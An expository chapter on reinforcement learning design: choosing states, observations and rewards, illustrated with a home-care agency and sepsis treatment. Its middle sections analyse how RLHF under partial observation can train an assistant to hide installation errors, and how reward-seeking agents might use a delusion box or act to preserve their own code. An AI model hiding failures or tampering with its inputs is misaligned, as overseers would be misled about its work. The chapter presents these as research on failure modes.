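If the state includes loneliness, the agent books long visits for lonely clients and short ones for the rest, for an average value of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. If the state doesn't distinguish lonely clients from the rest, long visits average (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and short visits also average 2, so no mix of the two can do better than 2. The agency loses a fifth of the attainable value even though its new reward is exactly right.

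The agency could not detect this from its figures, because the merged model predicts an average of 2 and the visits do average 2. Long and short visits would look equally good to a manager.

Engineers often choose the states early and adjust the reward later, because rewards are easier to change. Luo and colleagues' division between environment and task encourages this, but an environment can support a task only if its states keep the differences that matter for that task. Spare variables may be useful for later tasks, but keeping them makes the model larger.

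In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) reject the idea of a neutral state. A person crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, but when hailing a taxi she needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. In their theory, a goal is a ranking of possible patterns of experience, and a state is a class of patterns that rank equally. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as one, but if she also wants coffee, the routes past the café become a separate class. This describes people well, since they change goals all day. An artificial agent could regroup its experience in the same way only if its records still held the details. An agency that never recorded who was lonely could not later group people by loneliness.

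### Models that only need the right values

The same reasoning applies to world models learned from data. Engineers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should concentrate on the predictions that planning will use. Most planning repeats one calculation, the Bellman update, which resembles Bellman's equation but lets a given policy p choose the action:

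(Tᵖv)(s) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here the value function v can assign any values to states, and the model supplies the reward and the transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Value-equivalent models can otherwise differ greatly. Suppose a long visit leaves a client cheerful half the time, which is worth 4, and upset half the time, which is worth 0. One model predicts this correctly, while a second predicts that the client will always be calm, which is worth 2. Both give the visit an expected future value of 2, so a planner would choose the same action with either, even though the second model predicts something that never happens. If the agency later changes the value of an upset client to −6, the first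 model gives −1 and the second still gives 2.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of adequate models until only the true one remains. With 100 states and two actions, for example, a model has 19,800 free transition probabilities. Matching 50 independent value functions, under policies that cover both actions, leaves at most 10,000 of them free, and matching 100 leaves none. A model can be much simpler than the world only if people will use it to answer a limited range of questions.

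Within that range, value equivalence does save model capacity. In experiments on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for accurate prediction, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. The paper also interprets MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, as an instance of the principle, which suits games because a game's score always means the same thing.

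### How people simplify when they plan

People leave things out too, and Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether they do so sensibly. Their theory scores a simplified picture c of a task by

value of representation = U(plan made with c) − number of details in c

U measures how well the plan works in the real task rather than the simplified one. For example, someone who forgets the couch may plan an easy route through the living room and then trip over the couch.

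In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. As the theory predicted, people noticed the obstacles that affected their choice of route. Another experiment tested whether people just notice whatever lies close to their path. It used mazes in which some obstacles mattered a great deal to the plan but stood far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been in it. The theory again predicted how accurately people remembered the obstacles.

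Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One group of 88 looked at the same patterns while doing something else, and another of 80 followed a trail of markers along a route chosen by an earlier participant. The theory still helped to explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers. In a further version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they tended to uncover the ones the theory predicted.

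Across 825 people and nine measures, a version of the theory with fitted parameters accounted for between 30% and 87% of the variation in average responses from one obstacle to another. A follow-up, *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that how close obstacles are to one another also affects which ones people can use, and that people differ considerably. People also finished mazes faster on trials where their simplification departed from the theory's prediction, so the paper looks for other influences on both attention and speed. Because earlier studies had used simple, discrete tasks such as mazes, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving.

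The participants had an advantage over most artificial agents because they saw each maze in full and made a new simplification for each journey. An agent with a fixed set of states uses the same simplification for every journey and can't check the details that the modeller left out.

### Agents with many goals

If an agent with one goal can use a crude model, an agent that can pursue many goals should need a better one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalise and prove this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations because the world is its own best model.

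The theorem concerns an agent that receives goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the greatest number of steps in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

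√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In effect, the method offers the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a long visit leaves a client cheerful. She has the agent choose between two goals for the next ten long visits, either at most k cheerful results or more than k. Each goal requires a different first action, so she can tell from the agent's first move which goal it has chosen. If the true chance is 0.7, "more than six" will come true 65% of the time but "more than seven" only 38%. A capable agent will therefore choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7, and the observer concludes from this switch that the chance is about 0.7.

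For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a depth of 51 guarantees an error of at most about 0.105, and a depth of 5,001 reduces that to about 0.0105. The error can be larger relative to P when events are rare. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.007, nearly seven times P, so a very competent agent may know almost nothing about accidents that happen once in a thousand visits.

The theorem applies only if the environment has finitely many states, unchanging transition odds and at least two actions, and the agent sees the state and never chooses at random. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out anything irreversible. Richens and colleagues show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model at all. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part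 of the state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, and derives guarantees for individual transitions. An agent's competence with short visits is then evidence about how it models short visits, but not long ones.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. It applies equally to an agent that imagines the future and to a gigantic table of the right action for every goal, so Brooks's followers can accept it and still deny that intelligence works by consulting an inner map. The theorem also does not establish whether the states were well chosen, because the goals it covers are all sequences of the formal model's own states and actions. If those omit loneliness, an agent can be perfect at every one of these goals, and the world model that an observer extracts from it will omit loneliness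 too.

### Sepsis: choosing states for patients

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, repeatedly have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to support the patient's blood pressure with drugs called vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, built an MDP of these decisions from hospital records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to sort the measurements from each step into several hundred states. Each action combined a range of fluid doses with a range of vasopressor doses. The reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

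Clustering groups patients whose measurements are similar, which does not meet the criterion in any row of the ladder. Two patients can have similar readings and need different doses. One patient's blood pressure may have been falling all night while another's has been recovering, and unless some other measurement separates them, they share a state. Long time steps also lose information. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a nurse treats it within the same four hours, the model cannot represent which came first.

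Merging does more damage here than it did with the lonely clients, because doctors chose the treatments in the records and could see things that the records left out. Suppose one state contains 100 moderately ill patients and 100 gravely ill ones, whom a doctor at the bedside can tell apart. Doctors give the first group a low dose, and 10 die. They give the second group a high dose, and 40 die, though 60 would have died on the low dose. The merged records show 10% mortality on the low dose and 40% on the high one, so an agent that learns from them will choose the low dose for every patient. Its estimate will be 20 deaths among the 200 patients, but 70 will die, compared with 50 under the doctors.

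For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, ask whether the agent has access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions. They also ask how much data supports a new policy, since only patients whose doctors acted as it recommends give direct evidence about it. If doctor and policy agree half the time, independently at each step, they agree on all twelve steps for only one patient in 4,096. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, looked beyond the averages at the treatments the system would have recommended for individual patients, where a doctor would notice a strange prescription.

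Later studies have examined narrower questions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025), published in *JAMA*, considered only when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug. It used hourly steps and tested the resulting rule on records from hospitals whose data had not been used to derive it. The rule would have started vasopressin in more patients, and earlier, than doctors did. After statistical adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment resembled the rule were less likely to die in hospital.

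A single yes-or-no decision needs fewer distinctions than a full range of doses, and hourly steps preserve more of the order of events than longer ones. Adjustment still can't correct for something a doctor saw but nobody wrote down, though a randomised trial could, because chance would decide who received the drug early.

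## Observation: what the agent can detect and what its goals refer to

The doctors in the sepsis records could see signs of illness that never reached the database. Similarly, an agent often receives only partial evidence of the fact that matters, even though the state includes it. A POMDP describes that evidence with its observation function, O. Because the observation can differ from the state, a designer also has to decide which of them the reward depends on.

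### What "I'm fine" is worth

Suppose 30% of the home-care agency's clients are low in mood. The care worker asks each client how she is and logs the answer. Clients who are well say "I'm fine" 90% of the time, and clients who are low say it 60% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a client who says it is low:

P(low | "fine") = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 0.22

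The answer lowers the estimate only from 30% to 22%. Any other answer raises it to about 63%. The agent's belief state after "fine" is therefore 22% low and 78% well. In general, an agent with belief b that takes action a and receives observation o should move to the belief

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each possible state after the action, and O then weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one.

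A second "I'm fine" lowers the chance of low mood to 16% if the two answers are independent given the client's mood. If the client says it out of habit, the second answer adds no information, but an agent that assumes independence still lowers its estimate. The way the worker asks also matters. If she asks with her coat already on, perhaps 90% of low clients say "fine" too. The answer is then equally likely whether or not the client is low, so the correct estimate stays at 30%.

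Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every "fine" in the log, which averages 0.81 per visit. Curing every low mood would raise the average to 0.90, while getting every client to say "fine" would raise it to 1, even if no one's mood improved. The agent can therefore gain up to 0.09 per visit by improving moods and up to 0.19 by changing only the answers, and a brisk question takes less time than a long visit.

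### Choosing what to sense

The agency could pay for better information, such as a questionnaire or a nurse's phone call. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) ask when a limited set of sensors is good enough. Their "reward" is a quantity to minimise, such as the number of steps to a goal. They start with an MDP, a budget B and a threshold τ. The non-goal states are sorted into at most B groups, and the agent sees only which group the current state is in. The problem is to decide whether any such sorting lets the agent keep its expected reward at or below τ.

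In one example, an agent starts on a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. With full sight, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors on the two squares above the goal are enough to match this, because the agent can go right until it meets a sensor and then go down. If the sensors are instead on the middle and right squares of the top row, the average rises to 2.75.

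The kind of information matters as well as the amount. In another example, the goal is in the middle of a line of five positions, and each move succeeds half the time. An agent that sees only its distance from the goal doesn't know which way to go. If it chooses left or right by coin toss at every step, it needs ten steps on average. With memory, it needs about 4.7. An agent that sees only which side of the goal it is on does as well as one that sees everything, although both sensors distinguish just two groups of positions.

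Konsta and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. This is because agents may have unlimited memory, and for such agents it is already undecidable whether a given POMDP has a policy that meets a given threshold. The problem is decidable for agents that react only to the latest observation. It is NP-complete if they always make the same choice after the same observation. If they may randomise, it is in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Even then, exact answers for large models may take too long to compute.

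A sensor, like a distinction between states, is useful only relative to a reward. If the agency sets the reward at 1 per completed visit, a perfect mood sensor is useless.

### When the evaluator sees less than the agent

People who train AI systems have limited views too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, evaluators compare pairs of outputs and a program infers from their choices what to reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case in which the agent sees the full state and the evaluator doesn't. (The opposite case, in which designers see more than the agent, belongs with the theory of reward.)

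Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of states s. The evaluator sees only the observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and values o at the average of G under that belief, written (B·G)(o). She prefers o to o′ with probability

σ( β [ (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) ] ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A larger β means the human evaluator's choices are more consistent. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so if each state always produces the same observation, the program learns to reward behaviour for how good it looks to her.

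In their main example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. It can skip one of the packages, try to install it, or try to install it with any error messages redirected to where nobody will read them. The following numbers are invented. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, an open failure −6, a hidden failure −7 and skipping the package 0. The log is silent both when the assistant skips the package and when it hides a failure. A trusting user thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, and so values a silent log at −0.7. A suspicious user thinks the chance is 90%, and values it at −6.3.

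| The assistant's policy | True average value | How it looks to the trusting user | How it looks to the suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Try openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Try and hide errors | −1.5 | 1.65 | −1.15 |

The trusting user's feedback trains the assistant to hide errors, the worst of the three policies. The suspicious user's feedback trains it to attempt an installation that loses 1 on average, because skipping the installation, though sensible, looks to this user like hiding an error.

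Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Relative to the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ is higher and it looks better to her. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ is lower and it is actually worse. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to plan.

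They prove that, with deterministic observations, a policy that looks better than the best one must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus E⁺ minus E⁻, so a worse policy can look better only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

If the training program were given the evaluator's beliefs, it could correct for them. Suppose a coordinator rates visits from the logged answers, and a well client is worth 1 to her and a low client 0. With the beliefs worked out above, she values "fine" at 0.78 and any other answer at 0.37. The gap of 0.41 is 41% of the true gap between well and low, so a program given that percentage can recover the true gap. But if some low clients are grieving and others are lonely, and both groups give the same answers, the program can recover only an average value for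 the two, however many ratings it gets. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons determine G only up to a constant and an ambiguity of this kind, ker B ∩ im Γ. It consists of the changes to total reward that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that leave every expected value, and so every choice, the same (ker B).

They tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in two installation tasks, each with two settings for her beliefs. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

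However, people don't form probabilities over complete sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore represents a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the program had information about this mistaken belief, it could attribute their approval to grasping and reward only real grasps afterwards. The ambiguity about what the evaluators approve of disappears if their beliefs across all observations vary enough to span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur.

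Other work tries to give the evaluator better information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people to judge outcomes they have already experienced, because the agent can influence those judgements less than it can influence predictions. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues train a monitor that reads the agent's whole record and is rewarded for exposing deception that a separate verifier can confirm.

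Even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to limit what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as choosing an action that gives her a less informative signal when an otherwise equivalent action would give her a more informative one. The assistant might withhold a routine reading to signal something it has no other way to tell her. It might also hide information to find out what she prefers, which is unnecessary if she can tell it directly, or because she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts. If she knows the assistant's policy, her beliefs remain calibrated despite the interference, though less certain. Similarly, anyone who knows how the worker asked the coat-on question will correctly stay at 30%.

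### Inputs, models and the world

An agent may also be able to tamper with its own observations. It then matters which of three things its goal is about.

| What the goal is about | Version for the home-care agency | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's inputs | The log says "fine" | The agent changes the answers or the log |
| A variable in its model | The model estimates that the client is well | The model misreads the evidence |
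| The world | The client is well | Nobody has specified which part of the world "well" refers to |

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study goals that refer to an agent's inputs. They imagine a delusion box between the agent and its surroundings that replaces each observation o with d(o), where d is a function the agent writes itself. They compare four learning agents modelled on AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

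The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an agent whose average reward from its clients' answers is 0.81, this threshold is about 84%.

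The box lets an agent write its own observations. A goal-seeking agent, which aims for a particular pattern of observations, uses the box when that is the quickest way to produce the pattern. A prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, avoids using it constantly, because it learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it has written itself.

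Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent can already guarantee full reward, so its main remaining risk is that something changes the program that collects this reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own code. They present most of these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

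### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that people often judge how things are going from a model, not from what they can currently see. His dogs are out of sight and silent, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and counts them as reasonably happy. An agent could do the same by first inferring a model q from its history h, and then computing

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

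Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden variables, and u_q measures how good the history is if z really happened.

In the home-care example, this utility could be the estimated probability that the client is well, which is 78% after "fine" and 37% after any other answer. Since 81% of clients say "fine", the average is 0.81 × 0.78 + 0.19 × 0.37 = 0.70, the true share of clients who are well. If the worker asks with her coat on and the model takes this into account, "fine" is no longer evidence that the client is well, and the average is still 0.70. The agent gains nothing by influencing the answers, and it loses information that would have helped it decide who needs a long visit.

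Hibbard proves a similar result for a small artificial world with three switches, which usually run through a cycle of seven settings but misfire one time in a hundred. The agent sees two of the switches and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box that lets it overwrite its readings, but it never does so because its later guesses would be less accurate. If the switches never misfired, an agent that had learned the cycle would gain nothing from looking again. Hibbard gives examples like this one but doesn't prove that his approach works for a broad class of agents.

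The approach also depends on an accurate model. If the home-care model wrongly assumes that the worker asked properly when she had her coat on, the average estimate rises from 70% to about 74% even though nobody feels better. The agent then has a reason to prefer the coat-on question. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that a bad model causes trouble, but says the trouble is often much simpler than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

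An agent with an accurate model can still have a faulty utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which utility is a function of the state but depends only on the reward signal after any tampering. The states with the highest utility are then those in which the agent has fixed that signal at 1. Hibbard considers his proposal different in spirit because he wants utility to refer to things such as a person's health.

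A designer has to specify what the agent's goals refer to before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might include descriptions and pictures, and an algorithm must match the specification to a structure in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

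### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth asks what such a match would consist of. People care mostly about latent variables, such as trees or a neighbour's happiness, which they infer from raw sensory data rather than observe directly. They also care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

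But a latent variable is part of a model, and the model may be wrong. In Wentworth's example, a person who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. A machine that plans with the person's model will make bad predictions, but if it plans with its own model, that model may have no variable for what she values. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find what her variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

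Asking people for their preferences doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI system shows them pictures of possible worlds to rank. They will rank a world with a mass killing lower only if they notice it in the pictures, so the system may learn to prefer killings that stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its possible actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their understanding of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fit a premodern thinker's. People's behaviour is no better a guide, because they also care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

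If a modern language model already knows what people mean by "lonely", that probably helps with finding the right variable. But a program that trains the model on logged answers still rewards logged answers, even if the model can explain how they differ from loneliness. In cases like the ghosts, the right translation also depends on how the person would want to revise her values, which no matching algorithm can settle alone. If a woman who leaves food out for her grandfather's ghost stopped believing in ghosts, she might decide that what she valued was remembering him, or she might give up the custom.

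### When the model is replaced

The same problem can arise within a single agent that learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that defines its goal in terms of its model of the world, or ontology, and then replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, the definition no longer applies. The agent can't plan until somebody, or some procedure, gives the goal a meaning in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. AIXI avoids it because its goal is about its inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, but such a goal gives an agent a reason to use the delusion box.

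De Blanc translates the new states into the old ones. If U gives the utility of each state in the old model, and φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, the utility of a new state is the average of U under that distribution. The method finds φ together with a translation ψ in the opposite direction. For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same forecast as the new model does, and vice versa. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total.

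He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell when it is at either end, but the other cells look alike. It then learns that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end to the corresponding old end, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It divided the middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as one would hope.

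If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same φ would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. This is a compromise between the models, and the method cannot determine whether it is what the designer meant, because it compares states only by the observations and transitions they lead to. If a new model distinguished contented clients from heavily sedated ones, but both groups gave the same answers and responded to visits in the same way, the method could translate both as "well".

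De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Its search got stuck at several different solutions, even in the corridor.

### Variables that any good model contains

Translation would be easier if different minds had to share certain variables. Wentworth's essay suggests that "tree" might be one. Examining one tree helps predict others, so even a mind with a very different model could discover the pattern. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can be certain that another's model contains enough information to determine a given variable.

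They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable Λ, which is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ tells Alice nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be determined from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once it is known, the fine details of one portion give almost no further information about the other.

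If Λ is natural, any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine Λ, because his variable must contain all the information the two share, and Λ is part of that information. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanatory variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each of these alone determines Λ. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion, although the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

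Alice and Bob must agree both on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts, and Bob's variables must fully explain the connection between those parts. Many situations contain no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately, always with the same result, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Even then, Alice and Bob have to work out which word refers to which variable. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that minds converge in practice, such as babies learning a word from a handful of examples. In a related but still preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model may be rich enough for a linear translation into the features an evaluator cares about.

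A client's mood shows how demanding redundancy is. Before the worker asks anything, the uncertainty about whether a client's mood is low is 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. One answer reduces it to 0.80 bits on average, but for redundancy it would have to fall nearly to zero. If the client's mood stayed the same for fifty visits, fifty independent answers would nearly settle the question.

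## Reward: which aims a single number can express

A designer who knows exactly what a goal refers to still has to turn it into numbers. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that a designer can adequately describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a reward, a single number received at each step. The hypothesis concerns whether a suitable reward exists, not whether anyone will find it.

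*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) connects the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If reward can express every goal, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a related claim, that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. That could be true even if a single number could not express some goals, since an agent might develop perception, memory and planning while pursuing a goal that a number can express. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that building and aligning a general AI requires several rewards.

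The best general argument for the hypothesis is that anyone who acts has to make trade-offs. A home-care agency with 240 minutes to divide between clients has to decide how much company for one client is worth a bath for another. Writing that trade-off into a reward makes it explicit, so people can argue about it.

### What counts as a task

Testing the reward hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that doesn't mention reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises the reward she writes. Her reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the latest step but not on earlier ones.

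Alice's task can take three forms. It can be a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value from the starting state than any unacceptable policy. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal value. It can be a partial ordering of policies, with some excellent, some good and some to avoid. Or it can be a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, as in "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty". Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

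### Two neighbours

Suppose the care worker visits Ada and then her neighbour Ben, once each. The agency wants exactly one of them to get a long visit and doesn't mind which. The state records only whose house the worker is at. If (long, short) means a long visit to Ada and a short one to Ben, the value of a policy is

V(x, y) = R(Ada, x) + γ R(Ben, y)

and therefore

V(long, short) + V(short, long) = V(long, long) + V(short, short)

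because each side contains the same four terms. If the two policies on the left tie for best, with value v, the two on the right add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies best therefore makes two long visits, or none, equally good.

Dropping the requirement of a tie doesn't help, because if each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The equation also applies to the other two forms of task, since each policy here produces exactly one trajectory.

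The looser version helps with some tasks. If the agency would accept anything except two long visits, requiring the three acceptable policies to earn equal reward would again force the fourth to earn the same. The looser version allows a reward of 1 for each short visit, which (without discounting) gives the acceptable policies a total of 2 or 1 and the unacceptable one 0.

Abel and colleagues' own example has the same structure as the two neighbours, with two states and an agent that must take each action in exactly one of them. They also mention a task that is easy to state: always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward can express this task if the state contains only the agent's coordinates.

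Recording the length of Ada's visit in the state solves the neighbours' problem. Ben's house then corresponds to two states, one for each length of Ada's visit, and the agency can give a reward of 1 when Ben's visit is of the other length. Both acceptable policies receive 1 and both unacceptable ones receive 0. The full home-care model does not need this change, because the minutes left when the worker reaches Ben already show how long she spent with Ada.

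The manager could instead keep the record herself and give the same reward without adding to the agent's state. Bowling and colleagues define the goal over the designer's observations, which allows for cases like this one, where the designer observes more than the agent does. The reward would then rank the agent's four policies correctly. But a long visit to Ben would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for reasons the agent couldn't see. Standard learning methods assume that the state accounts for the reward, so they might learn badly from this reward.

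Another counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Alice may care what Bob would do there, but two policies that differ only in that state have the same value from the start. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption, because the two policies produce identical histories. An agency might still want a worker who wouldn't steal from an unlocked drawer, even if every drawer is locked, presumably because somebody may forget to lock one. A reward can take account of that possibility, even if it is unlikely.

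### Checking a task by computer

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test of whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a given finite environment. For a set of acceptable policies, the test calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the unknown rewards and adding the results gives the policy's value. The test then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value, and give every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action a value at least ε lower. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards express the task.

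Single changes are enough because a policy that is not optimal can always be improved by changing its action in some state. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but only 40 differ from a given policy by one action. In the case of the two neighbours, the requirements are

V(long, long) + ε ≤ v and V(short, short) + ε ≤ v

Adding them gives 2v + 2ε ≤ 2v, so ε can't be above zero and the test reports that no reward exists.

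The calculation takes polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers. If they must come from a finite set, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 5, the problem is NP-hard. The method can also search for one reward that works in several environments. Such a reward may not exist even if the task can be expressed in each environment separately, so a reward designed for one branch of an agency may not suit another.

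Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point, usually in environments with four states and three actions. They varied six features, including the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. Nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the example of the two neighbours, whose acceptable policies differ at both houses. However, most random sets probably correspond to nothing that anyone would want. The experiment therefore shows that inexpressible tasks are common among possible tasks, but not how common they are among real ones.

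A second experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A Q-learning agent quickly learned one of them when given a reward constructed by the test, but settled on slightly different behaviour when given the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

### Five conditions on a goal

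Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries that yield one history or another by chance. Preferences between policies follow from the lotteries they produce. They then ask which preferences a reward can represent, and find five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. They may be equally good, but there must be a verdict.
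- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
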